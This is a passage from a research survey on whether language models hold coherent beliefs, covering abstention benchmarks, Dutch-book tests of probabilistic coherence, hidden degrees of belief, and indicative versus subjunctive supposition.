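The models' answers as listeners often conflicted with their answers as speakers. Most of the Qwen and Gemma models, and Haiku, ruled out the Moorean sentence when Robin had seen that the gate was closed but still believed it was open. When told that she had said it, they accepted those situations as plausible explanations. Across the four model families, listeners accepted 2% to 34% of the situations that the same models had ruled out as speakers, and 27% to 58% when they reasoned first. Only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting gave matching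 speaker and listener answers in every situation.

The models' written reasoning suggests why. In 70% of the reasoning texts written without context, the models cited Moore's paradox or a rule that sincere assertion implies belief, and then rejected the sentence. They never used Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what she could say. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, but caution that written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer.

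The way Zheng and colleagues count mismatches may exaggerate the conflict. They count a sentence as "ruled out" if the speaker gives it a probability below a threshold, which lay between 0.04 and 0.15 depending on the model. Suppose a speaker gives the Moorean sentence a probability of 0.03 in one situation and 0.002 in each of the other eleven. The sentence counts as ruled out in all twelve. But if the situations are equally likely beforehand, a listener who hears the sentence should assign the first situation a probability of 0.03 / (0.03 + 11 × 0.002), or about 0.58. This would count as a mismatch even though the listener had followed Bayes' theorem exactly. Zheng and colleagues use the threshold because models sometimes give a rating of 1 to things that Robin would never say, so the small probabilities may be noise. Comparing the full ratings would help show whether the threshold exaggerates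 the conflict.

### "I don't know" and "it is not known"

The models can correctly answer that a person shouldn't make a claim without evidence, but models often make such claims themselves. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, but the dog's weight isn't given. Other questions have false premises, depend on personal opinion, leave the user's intention unclear, have answers that may be out of date, or have no known answer.

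Models were best at abstaining on questions with no known answer, and they abstained almost perfectly on one set of these. They struggled with the other types of question. Size hardly mattered. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. On questions whose answers had changed since training, the more accurate models tended to abstain less.

The benchmark counts "I don't know", "nobody knows" and a caveat about missing information all as abstention, so these results do not show whether models can distinguish questions they can't answer from questions nobody can answer. A small language model classifies the responses, and it was right in 88% of the cases that people checked.

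Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, come closer to testing the distinction. They gave 18 models and model variants more than 3,500 questions. For each question, a model could answer, label the question "data uncertain" if it had no single objective answer, or label it "model uncertain" if it had an answer that the model could not give. The correct response to an answerable question therefore depends on whether that model can answer it.

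Most models were better at spotting flawed questions than at reporting their own limits. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 for "data uncertain" and 29 for "model uncertain" on factual questions. But GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 67 for "model uncertain" on the same questions and above 80 on mathematical ones, so some models make the distinction fairly well.

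Models sometimes confused gaps in their own knowledge with gaps in the question, in both directions. To answer one question, a model had to give the text of a joke that someone removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. The question has a definite answer, but models that couldn't give it often called the question vague or unverifiable. Another question was how much chocolate two people made in a day, with no information about how fast either of them worked. Models often introduced variables for the missing numbers and then described not finding the values as their own failure.

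The "data uncertain" label is still too broad to show whether models represent a question as unsolved. It applies to ambiguous questions, missing information and matters of opinion, none of which resembles a clearly stated conjecture that nobody has proved. A direct test would pair such conjectures with equally technical theorems that have obscure published proofs. To pass, a model would have to answer "nobody knows" for the conjectures and "I don't know" for any theorems it did not recognise.

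Any such test also has to rule out the shortcut of declining every question in the future tense. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) checks for this in a model trained on random future events. The check includes answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour, and unknowable ones about the present, such as what a covered die shows. The model declined all 15 present-tense questions about purely random outcomes, but only about 3% of the answerable present-tense questions. This is evidence against the shortcut, although 15 questions is a very small sample.

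### The effect of reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the models they were trained from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, including on mathematics and science. Letting these models reason for longer made them more accurate, but it did not improve abstention and often made it worse. For OpenAI's o1, the effect of more reasoning was mixed. The written reasoning often expressed doubts that were missing from the final answer.

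A monitor might detect that a question is unanswerable before the model gives its final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) trains a probe on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions. The probe scores the model's activations during reasoning and flags the question as unanswerable when the score passes a threshold.

Ren and colleagues found more mixed results when they tested five sizes of Qwen3 with and without extended reasoning. On mathematical questions, the average of the two label scores was lower with reasoning for all five, and the largest model's score for "model uncertain" dropped from 84.8 to 0. On factual questions, the average was higher with reasoning for four of the five. The comparison is not exact, because the "model uncertain" score depends on which questions a model fails, and these differ with and without reasoning.

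Ren and colleagues suspect that reasoning models learn to expect every problem to have a solution. The usual rewards would encourage this. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, guessing never scores lower than abstaining.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B with different rewards on ordinary mathematical problems, very hard ones and ones with missing information. A correct answer or a correct label earned 1 point. Saying "model uncertain" about an ordinary problem earned 0, and other errors cost 1 point. If the model has a probability p of solving an ordinary problem, answering earns 2p − 1 points on average, so it should answer only if p is above one half.

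| Mathematical questions | Accuracy | "Data uncertain" score | "Model uncertain" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 72.3 | 68.6 | 23.3 |
| Trained only on answerable problems | 72.7 | 21.4 | 13.3 |
| Trained with rewards for the right label | 73.4 | 68.5 | 53.5 |

Accuracy hardly differs between the rows, so the training problems and rewards seem to affect abstention more than reasoning itself does. Although all the training problems were mathematical, the "model uncertain" score on factual questions also rose, from 7.6 to 20.7. That is still low, and training used the same labels as the test.

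## Whether a model's answers express one coherent degree of belief

Suppose a model gives a candidate a 0.7 chance of winning next year's election and a 0.4 chance of not winning. Nobody can tell yet whether either estimate is good, but together they are incoherent, because the two credences should add up to 1 whatever the result. Researchers can therefore test coherence on open questions by comparing a model's answers with one another, without knowing the correct answers.

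### Dutch books

Betting losses can measure the conflict between a model's answers. Suppose a model gives a claim A a credence of 0.7 and not-A a credence of 0.4. A ticket on a claim pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in A should consider 0.70 a fair price for a ticket on A, whether she is buying or selling. If the model acts on its answers, it will pay 0.70 for a ticket on A and 0.40 for a ticket on not-A. Exactly one of them pays out, so the model spends 1.10 to get 1 back and loses 0.10 whether or not A is true. A set of bets that guarantees someone a loss in this way is called a Dutch book. If the two credences added up to less than 1, the other party would buy both tickets from the model. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that credences in a finite set of claims allow a Dutch book if and only if they are incoherent.

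The argument assumes a single fair price, which someone who suspends judgement may not have. She might pay at most 0.30 for either ticket and refuse to sell either for less than 0.70. Nobody can build a Dutch book against her, because if she buys both tickets, she spends at most 0.60 and gets 1 back, and if she sells both, she receives at least 1.40 and pays out 1. Dragonevskiy (2026) explains in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that such price ranges avoid a sure loss as long as at least one coherent set of credences fits inside them. So leaving a question open does not make anyone incoherent, but the experiments below can't show this because they require a single number as the answer.

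### Bets on stock returns

A search for every possible Dutch book requires events with exact logical relations. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) built such events from stock returns in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. A model receives a stock's last 60 daily returns, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, and estimates the chance that the next day's return will fall in a given range. The four basic ranges are below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. They combine into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, such as "between −1 and 1". The model gets each question in a separate session, so it cannot see its other answers. If it refuses to answer, it gets the question again.

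A computer then finds the bets with the largest guaranteed profit:

profit = max over b of min over j of Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i), with Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1.

Here p_i is the model's probability for event i, b_i is the stake on that event (negative for a bet against it), and M_ij is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The minimum is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome, and the maximum is taken over bets to make that profit as large as possible. The limit on total stakes keeps the profit finite. This is a linear program, which computers can solve exactly.

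The profit also equals the smallest change that would make the answers coherent, where the size of a change is the most that any one answer moves. For credences of 0.7 and 0.4, the profit is 0.05 per unit staked, and lowering each answer by 0.05, to 0.65 and 0.35, makes them add up to 1. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The last figure should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two. Bets of a third of a unit on each event earn about 0.011 whatever the stock does.

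Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 combinations of stock and date. The most coherent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with an average profit of 0.002, which is small but about 40 times the most that rounding could produce. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, with an average profit of 0.199. On average, at least one of its 14 answers would have had to move by about 20 percentage points for the set to be coherent.

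The method also works for questions that nobody can answer yet. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, the average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the average for the next day's return. The longer and more complicated prompt may explain part of the difference.

### Related events and irrelevant details

Answers became less coherent when the events had more logical connections. This is partly automatic, because adding events can never lower the largest guaranteed profit. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of equal size, each with four questions about one stock and four about two stocks together. In the linked sets, the four joint events made up a single event. For example, "stock A falls below −1" splits into four cases, one for each range of stock B, and their probabilities must add up to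 the probability of the whole event. In the other sets, the joint events were parts of different events, so no such sum applied. The profit was about 0.001 higher for the linked sets, and about 0.002 higher in a similar comparison with two days instead of two stocks.

Irrelevant details had a larger effect. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person asking, for instance that she had drunk coffee that morning or that her phone battery was at 70%. Most of these notes made the answers less coherent, in the worst cases by a factor of about ten. The largest effects came from a note that she felt optimistic and another that her gut feeling was a probability of around 70%. Even if her optimism is weak evidence about the stock, evidence should move credences from one coherent set to another. The notes probably reduce coherence by pulling every answer in the same direction. For example,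 "70%" may raise both the probability that an event will happen and the probability that it won't.

### One conversation or many

Random variation explains little of this. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same number in all five attempts for 95% of the questions, so averaging over attempts helped only slightly. Asking about an event and its complement together reduced the profit, and asking all 14 questions in one prompt reduced it almost to the level that rounding alone would cause.

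Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar effect with questions about future events, such as whether a film will get a rating of 95% or higher. They tested three rules:

- Two wordings of the same event should get the same probability.
- Probabilities of events that cover all possibilities without overlapping should add up to 1.
- An event should be at least as likely as any event that implies it.

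When each question was asked in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and rule produced a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios. When the questions were asked in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting common representation to apply them to.

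Coherent answers within one conversation are limited evidence of belief, because a model that has just written 0.7 for A can write 0.3 for not-A by subtraction, even if the 0.7 was arbitrary. Asking about A and not-A in separate conversations prevents this, but it tests whether the network's weights lead different instances to matching answers, not whether one instance has a settled view.

### Which rules of probability fail

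*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) classifies incoherence by the rule it violates, using 160 items that each have exactly three possible labels. In 100 items, the labels are that one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, they are that passages from a medical study support a yes answer, a no answer or neither. For each label, the researchers asked whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. They also asked, once per item, which of the three applies.

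They compared Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model that they ran without extended reasoning. The table shows how far each system's answers were from each rule on average. For Qwen, it uses the probability of the first token.

| Rule | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| "It is X" and "it is not X" add up to 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
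| "It is X", "it is Y" and "it is Z" add up to 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| "It is X or Y" equals "it is X" plus "it is Y" | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| "It is not X" equals "it is Y or Z" | 0.060 | 0.106 |
| A claim is no likelier than a claim it implies | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| The yes-or-no answer for X equals the multiple-choice one | 0.091 | 0.131 |

The probabilities usually had the right order but did not sum to 1. Jev's total for the three labels averaged 1.14, because it assigned slightly too much to each one. Qwen's total averaged 0.71. Qwen also rejected both a claim and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When the label was "entailment", for example, it gave an average of 0.11 to "it is entailment" and 0.42 to "it is not entailment".

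Qwen's verbalised probabilities missed the negation rule by 0.122 on average, and its answers for a claim and its negation tended to add up to more than 1 instead of less. Since the network and the questions were the same, some of the incoherence must come from how the probability was read off. Some may also come from wording, which the study did not test with neutral paraphrases. Jev's answers to "not X" and "Y or Z", which described the same event, differed by about as much as its answers broke the negation rule.

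Jev's errors were larger when it was unsure, which matters for open questions. It missed the negation rule by 0.142 when its probability for a label was within 0.2 of one half, but by only 0.018 when the probability was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Qwen's first-token probabilities did not fit the rule better at higher confidence.

### One hidden degree of belief

Smolin and Wilder compare many answers about the same claim, whereas the tests so far compare answers about different claims. They use 500 cases in each of three domains, where the claim is that a patient has chronic kidney disease, that a certain player is a werewolf in a game of hidden roles, or that one version of a survey experiment produced a higher average response than the other. For every case, a model answers 16 prompts. In three of them it rates how likely the claim is, once as a number, once on a verbal scale and once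 by choosing a range. In the other 13 it makes a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has one hidden degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1. The stated probability varies randomly around z. For decision j, the chance of a yes is given by

logit Pr(yes | z) = α_j + β_j logit(z), with β_j > 0,

where logit(z) = ln[z / (1 − z)]. The constants α_j and β_j belong to the prompt and are the same for all cases. They set the value of z at which the model switches from no to yes, and how sharp the switch is. Each case therefore has only one number of its own, which has to account for all 16 answers.

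After fitting the constants on other cases, Smolin and Wilder estimated z for a new case from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The choices of weak models followed z only loosely. Adding a second hidden number or allowing a more flexible link between z and the answers made almost no difference. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

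z might merely summarise the case. A patient's old age and diabetes, for example, could raise all 16 answers directly, without the model forming a belief that links them. A branching experiment helps address this possibility because it keeps the case fixed. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case five times without asking for a number. They then continued each reasoning text five times with a request for a probability. Differences between the reasoning texts accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case. Answers that followed the same text also usually predicted one another better than answers that followed different texts, though answers that followed different texts still had some predictive power.

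So the degree of belief depends on more than the case, and instances of one model reach different views as they reason. But any view they share may be in the written reasoning. If the reasoning includes a statement that the patient is at low risk, later answers can agree simply because that statement is in the model's input each time.

### Bets, thresholds and stated probabilities

The decision prompts also allow a test of framing effects, which are changes in a choice when only its description changes. Smolin and Wilder put the same choice to a model in three ways:

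- Screen the patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 10%.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case is nine times as costly as screening a healthy patient.
- Decide whether to accept a bet that wins 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not.

With a credence of p, the bet's expected gain is 9p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 0.1. The costs lead to the same threshold, so a model that aims for the best expected result should switch from no to yes at p = 0.1 in all three versions.

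GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in this comparison, came closest to the instructed thresholds, and its thresholds differed little between the framings. Weaker models used different thresholds for equivalent choices and often accepted a bet only at a higher probability. Smolin and Wilder do not call this irrational, because someone who dislikes risk might also refuse a bet that is favourable on average.

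A model's stated probabilities may leave out some of the information it relied on, even if its decisions match them. Suppose it gives 100 patients a 20% chance of disease and decides to screen half of them. If the screened half turn out to be ill more often, the model used information that its 20% estimate left out. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test whether stated probabilities could be the beliefs behind a model's actions. If they are, the model's decisions should not help predict the outcome among cases given the same probability. Smolin and Wilder apply the same test to z and find little leftover information in capable models. Unlike a Dutch book, this test requires known outcomes, so researchers cannot use it on a question that is still open.

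### Predictable and still open to a Dutch book

A model can pass Smolin and Wilder's test even if its stated probabilities are incoherent. Suppose its degree of belief in A is 0.65, but it always adds 0.05 when it states its belief in a claim. Its answers are then 0.70 for A and 0.40 for not-A. Someone who knows about the added 0.05 can predict both answers exactly from the single number 0.65, yet anyone who bet on both claims at those probabilities would pay 1.10 for tickets that return 1. Smolin and Wilder would not detect the problem, because all their prompts concern the same claim and none asks about its negation.

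Framing can produce a similar conflict. A model with a credence of 15% might choose to screen because its threshold for screening is 10%, but refuse the equivalent bet because it requires at least 25% for any bet. A single degree of belief, with a different threshold for each framing, predicts both choices. Smolin and Wilder suggest that this describes some of the weaker models, whose answers reflect a common degree of belief that they don't convert consistently into numbers and choices.

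But some Dutch books have a deeper cause. Dragonevskiy imagines a training text by two authors, one who asserts A and one who denies it. They write equal amounts, but the first writes 70% of the formal passages and the second writes 70% of the informal ones. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives A a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after an informal one. Both are correct predictions of what comes next. But a user can buy a ticket on A for 0.30 by asking informally, sell it for 0.70 by asking formally, and keep 0.40 whether or not A is true.

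In this case, the two answers do not express a single credence in A. A larger model or more text of the same kind would not change this, because training to predict text never compares the probabilities of one claim in two contexts. But the proof covers only that kind of training, and developers also train models in other ways that could reduce the difference.

Dutch books alone therefore cannot show whether a model lacks a degree of belief or expresses it badly. To help distinguish the two, we can test whether one number per claim predicts the model's answers in every context. It still does if the distortion is regular, as with the constant 0.05, but not if formal and informal questions produce unrelated answers.

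### Are people any better?

Dragonevskiy gives some support to Smolin and Wilder's reply that people are incoherent too, arguing that nobody with limited time can be perfectly coherent. Checking a large set of logically related claims for full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

But comparing models with people only answers an argument about whether models have beliefs. It doesn't make the models' probabilities safe to use, and models don't always fail in the way people do. When people judge three or more possibilities separately, their probabilities tend to add up to more than 1. Jev's do too, but Qwen's first-token probabilities add up to less than 1. People also tend to judge an event more likely when someone lists the ways it could happen. Li, He and Li found the opposite in both systems, which gave "Y or Z" a lower probability than "not X". One family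 of theories attributes some human incoherence to random noise in judgement. Noise can't be the main explanation for GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, because the model nearly always gave the same answer when asked again.

Models are not always less coherent than people. Li, He and Li cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to 1 almost perfectly. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models but no people, so their results don't show whether a bookmaker could have exploited people more or less than the models.

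### Coherent but wrong

Coherent credences can all be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No one can make a Dutch book against him, though he will lose almost every bet. A system's credences can also be coherent even if it ignores the item it is asked about. If it answers 1/3 whenever Li, He and Li ask whether a label applies and 2/3 whenever they ask whether it does not, it satisfies all their rules.

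Training a model for coherence can make its answers uninformative. This happened in half of the runs when Dragonevskiy trained small models to avoid Dutch books. Adding a reward for matching known facts solved the problem. However, a model with 7 billion parameters was both almost perfectly coherent and nearly certain on most questions, which suggests overconfidence more than good judgement.

Incoherence is still evidence of error, even when nobody knows the answer. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. For the model that gives 0.7 to A and 0.4 to not-A, the two squared errors add up to 0.25 if A is true and 0.85 if it is false. The coherent pair 0.65 and 0.35 would have a lower total either way, 0.245 or 0.845. Moving any incoherent set of probabilities to the nearest coherent one (by squared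 distance) always reduces the total error. But the reduction here is only 0.005, and individual answers may get worse even as the total improves.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of correcting inconsistent forecasts from GPT-5.1, which had access to search results. For each forecast, they generated related questions, such as its negation and broader or narrower versions of the event. Moving the answers to the nearest consistent set reduced the Brier score, where lower is better, by 2.8% on the original questions. Asking a language model with no special training to reconcile the answers also made them fully consistent, but raised the score by 4.0%. A smaller model trained to weigh the reasoning behind each forecast reduced the score the most, by 9.3%, though it left some inconsistencies. Without access to that reasoning,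 the reduction was only 2.7%, so most of the gain seems to have come from the evidence behind the forecasts and not from making the numbers agree.

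## Supposing that a claim is true

The rules of coherence also apply to claims that a model only supposes. There are two main kinds of supposition. In one, when a user asks the model to suppose A, the probability it gives to B should be its conditional probability Pr(B | A). Supposing A in the other way raises a different question about B, and the answer is often a different number. Experimenters who write "suppose" or "if" in a prompt seldom distinguish between the two.

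### Indicative and subjunctive supposition

Philosophers illustrate the difference with a pair of sentences that goes back to an essay by Ernest Adams from 1970:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Somebody killed Kennedy, so almost everyone accepts that if Oswald didn't do it, someone else did. But a person who believes that Oswald acted alone will deny that if he hadn't done it, someone else would have.

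In indicative supposition, we keep the known facts, such as Kennedy's murder, and consider what else is true if the claim is true. In subjunctive supposition, we consider what would have happened if things had gone differently. Arló Costa, in *Hypothetical revision and matter-of-fact supposition*, quotes an example from the philosopher James Joyce. On the indicative reading, if Shakespeare did not write *Hamlet*, someone else must have, since the play exists. On the subjunctive reading, if Shakespeare had not written *Hamlet*, it probably would not exist.

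The difference matters for the user who asks about her blood-pressure drug. If regulators did withdraw it this week, they probably found something wrong with it, so she has reason to worry about the tablets she has already taken. If they had withdrawn it, the tablets would be no more dangerous than they are now, because a withdrawal doesn't change what is in them. A model that confuses the two suppositions will either alarm or reassure her for no good reason.

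### Conditioning and imaging

Suppose someone wonders whether a pharmacy across town is open. The staff switch on an illuminated sign when they open and sometimes forget to switch it off when they close. She considers three possibilities, or worlds. Let A be the claim that the sign is lit and B the claim that the pharmacy is open.

| World | Probability | After conditioning on A | After imaging on A |
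|---|---|---|---|
| Sign lit, pharmacy open (A and B) | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Sign lit, pharmacy closed (A, not B) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| Sign dark, pharmacy closed (neither) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning handles the indicative supposition. It removes the world with the dark sign and divides the probabilities of the other two by 0.4, so they add up to 1 again. The probability that the pharmacy is open becomes 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, so if the sign is lit, the pharmacy is probably open.

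Imaging, which David Lewis proposed in 1976, handles the subjunctive one. It removes no probability and rescales nothing. Instead, each world passes its whole probability to the nearest world in which the supposition is true:

Pr_A(B) = Σ_w Pr(w) × [1 if B is true in the A-world nearest to w, otherwise 0].

The two worlds with a lit sign are their own nearest A-worlds, so they keep 0.3 and 0.1. The nearest A-world to the one with the dark sign is the one where the sign is lit but the pharmacy is still closed, because switching on the sign doesn't open the pharmacy. That world receives the 0.6, which raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.7. The probability that the pharmacy is open is therefore 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.30, the same as before, so switching the sign on would not have made the pharmacy more likely to be open.

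The answer of 0.75 follows from the three probabilities alone, but the answer of 0.30 also depends on a judgement about which worlds are nearest. If the switch for the sign also unlocked the doors, the 0.6 would move to the world where the pharmacy is open, and imaging would give 0.9. A model therefore needs only its credences to suppose indicatively, but it also needs some grasp of what causes what to suppose subjunctively.

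### The Ramsey test, Adams's thesis and Lewis's result

The idea behind the indicative case comes from a footnote in Frank Ramsey's "General Propositions and Causality" (1929). When two people argue about whether q will be true if p is, and both are unsure whether p is true, Ramsey says they are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge", arguing about q on that basis, and fixing their degrees of belief in q given p. Philosophers call this the Ramsey test. To judge "if p, then q", you suppose p and see how strongly you then believe q.

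Adams made the test quantitative by proposing that an indicative conditional "if A, then B" is acceptable to the degree Pr(B | A), so "if the sign is lit, the pharmacy is open" is acceptable to the degree 0.75. Lewis proved in "Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities" (1976) that Pr(B | A) cannot in general equal the probability that the conditional is true.

In outline, write A → B for the conditional and assume that its probability equals Pr(B | A), whatever one may have learned. Someone who learns that the pharmacy is open must then be certain of the conditional, because Pr(B | A and B) = 1. Someone who learns that it is closed must give the conditional a probability of 0, because Pr(B | A and not B) = 0. By the ordinary rules of probability,

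Pr(A → B) = 1 × Pr(B) + 0 × Pr(not B) = Pr(B) = 0.3.

But the assumption required 0.75. The same argument works for any A that is possible both with and without B, so the assumption would mean that no such A is evidence for or against B. That is absurd, so the probability that a conditional is true is not always the conditional probability.

Adams answered that indicative conditionals are not true or false in the ordinary way. On his view, someone who accepts "if A, then B" assigns a high probability to B given A, rather than believing some further claim. Subjunctive conditionals are easier to treat as true or false. According to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, "if A were true, B would be true" is true if B is true in the nearest world where A is true. Lewis showed that the probability of such a conditional is then the probability B has after imaging on A.

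Adams's thesis also needs an extra rule for conditionals whose "if" clause someone gives a probability of zero, because the formula for conditional probability then divides by zero. Adams sometimes counted all such conditionals as certain. *Entailment in Probability of Thresholded Generalizations* (2013) notes that he used this convention in papers from 1966 and 1986 but not in his 1975 book. Under this convention, someone who is certain that Oswald killed Kennedy would have to accept both "if Oswald didn't, someone else did" and "if Oswald didn't, nobody did".

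### Why supposing differs from learning

Arló Costa avoids this result by distinguishing expectations from certainties. Both have a probability of 1, but only certainties keep it under every supposition. For example, someone may expect that Oswald alone killed Kennedy and be certain that somebody did. Similarly, if someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, the probability that she will eventually stop is 1. Yet it makes sense to suppose that the coin lands tails forever, so her stopping is an expectation and not a certainty.

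To allow such suppositions, Arló Costa starts from conditional probabilities instead of calculating them by division. They must satisfy

Pr(B and C | A) = Pr(B | A) × Pr(C | A and B),

which makes sense even if A has a probability of zero. A believer in Oswald's sole guilt can then suppose that he is innocent and conclude that someone else fired.

Some claims still can't sensibly be supposed in the indicative. "If nobody had killed Kennedy, Johnson wouldn't have become president" is sensible, but "if nobody did kill Kennedy, then Johnson didn't become president" is absurd, because we know that Johnson did. People tend to answer such a supposition with a joke, such as "then I am the Pope". So a model that objects to an instruction to suppose something absurd may have understood the instruction but read it as indicative.

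Arló Costa's main concern is that rules for supposing are not rules for changing one's mind. Theories of belief change often include a success axiom, which requires that someone who revises their beliefs with a claim ends up believing it. This is doubtful as a rule for learning, because people can reject what they hear, but it is part of what supposing means. A model that receives an unverified report of a drug withdrawal may reject it. But if the user asks the model to suppose that the drug was withdrawn, it can't just answer that the supposition is false.

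Beliefs, however, are easier to set aside for the sake of argument than to give up. Someone who is certain of a claim seems to have no reason to drop it without new evidence, but she can easily set it aside while she goes on believing it. A supposition should therefore have its full effect while it lasts and none afterwards. The tests below check each half of this requirement, and later experiments compare a model's answers after it supposes a claim with its answers after it learns that claim.

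### Models and the Ramsey test

*If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (Orth, Mondorf and Plank, 2025) comes close to testing whether Adams's thesis describes language models. It uses 144 conditionals from a psychological study of people. In one group, Nicole has sensitive skin and wants a tan. The first half of "If Nicole sunbathes on the beach, then she will get sunburned" supports the second, but the two halves of "If Nicole knows what a computer is, then she will get sunburned" are unrelated. Each model rated three things from 0 to 100: how likely the outcome is when the model is told to suppose the first half is true, how likely the whole conditional is, and how acceptable it is.

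If the thesis fitted a model, the model's acceptability ratings would match its conditional probabilities, whether or not the two halves were related. None of the four models quite did this. When the halves were unrelated, a 10-point rise in conditional probability went with a 6.5-point rise in Llama 3.1 70B's ratings, but only a 2.1-point rise in Qwen 2.5 72B's. When the first half supported the second, Qwen's rise was 3.5 points larger, while Llama's was almost unchanged.

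Llama 3.1 70B thus came closest to the thesis, which made its ratings less like people's. People give low ratings to "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working", although the TV will probably work whatever he wears. Other models were also somewhat sensitive to relevance, but less consistently than people, and the larger ones were not reliably closer to human ratings.

Orth and colleagues also calculated the probability the models assigned to the sentences as text. These figures correlated only weakly with the stated probabilities (between 0.07 and 0.19). This supports Wagner and Abend's warning that the probability of words is not the probability of what they describe. All the prompts in the study are indicative, and the models date from 2024.

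### Leaving a supposition behind

The classic test for subjunctive suppositions uses a sentence about vegetarian cats. *Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2023) compared the probabilities that five early language models gave to "fish" and "cabbages" as the last word of a short text. The table shows how often GPT-3, the strongest of the five, gave the vegetarian ending the higher probability in more than 10,000 generated items of this kind.

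| Text before the last word | Vegetarian ending preferred |
|---|---|
| Families would feed cats with… | 14.7% |
| Because cats are carnivores, people love them. Families would feed cats with… | 2.5% |
| If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with… | 71.3% |
| If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. In reality, families feed cats with… | 28.0% |

GPT-3 usually favored the word that fit the supposition, but usually not after "In reality". Even then, it favored that word in 28.0% of cases, almost twice the share without any supposition. GPT-2's share barely changed, from 53.7% before "In reality" to 51.9% after it. In most of the models, the word "vegetarians" seems to have made "cabbages" more likely, whether the sentence was about the imagined world or the real one.

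In another experiment, Li, Yu and Ettinger replaced the cats with unspecified pets, so that general knowledge would not settle the answer. With no introduction, GPT-3 preferred "fish" in 73.8% of cases. They then tested a text that began "If the pets were vegetarians" and continued "In fact, people feed the pets with…". The opening implies that the pets are not vegetarians, so it should not have lowered the figure. It fell to 47.6%, which means the supposition had affected what the model predicted about the actual pets.

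Models can make the same mistake when they read for information. In *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024) gave models a short text and a question to answer from that text alone. If the text states that Zorg is a stew, the answer to "What is Zorg?" is "a stew". If it contains only "If Zorg were a stew…", the right response is "None", because the text does not establish what Zorg is. The invented name prevents models from relying on what they learned in training.

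GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral handled plain statements about invented things almost perfectly, but when a text was only hypothetical, they often answered questions it left open. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral mostly went by the text when it stated that a familiar thing, such as the Polish stew *bigos*, was something else, but often relied on what they already knew when the text only supposed this. These models are two or more generations old, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often it happens now.

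It is unclear whether models have an internal marker for supposition. Sparse autoencoders are networks that break a model's activations down into many simpler features, which researchers name after the texts that activate them. In *SharedSAE* (2026), a feature labelled as conditional mood in hypothetical clauses activates on the word "would", even in "It would seem from their paper", where nothing is being supposed. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature for hypothetical situations that activates on "have" after "would" or "could". Both features may track grammar that often accompanies supposition. A marker for supposition itself would have to stay active through every sentence that depends on the "if" and turn off at a phrase like "in reality".

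### Supposing in order to refute

Some problems require a supposition only so that one can reject it. In knights-and-knaves puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire*, give this example:

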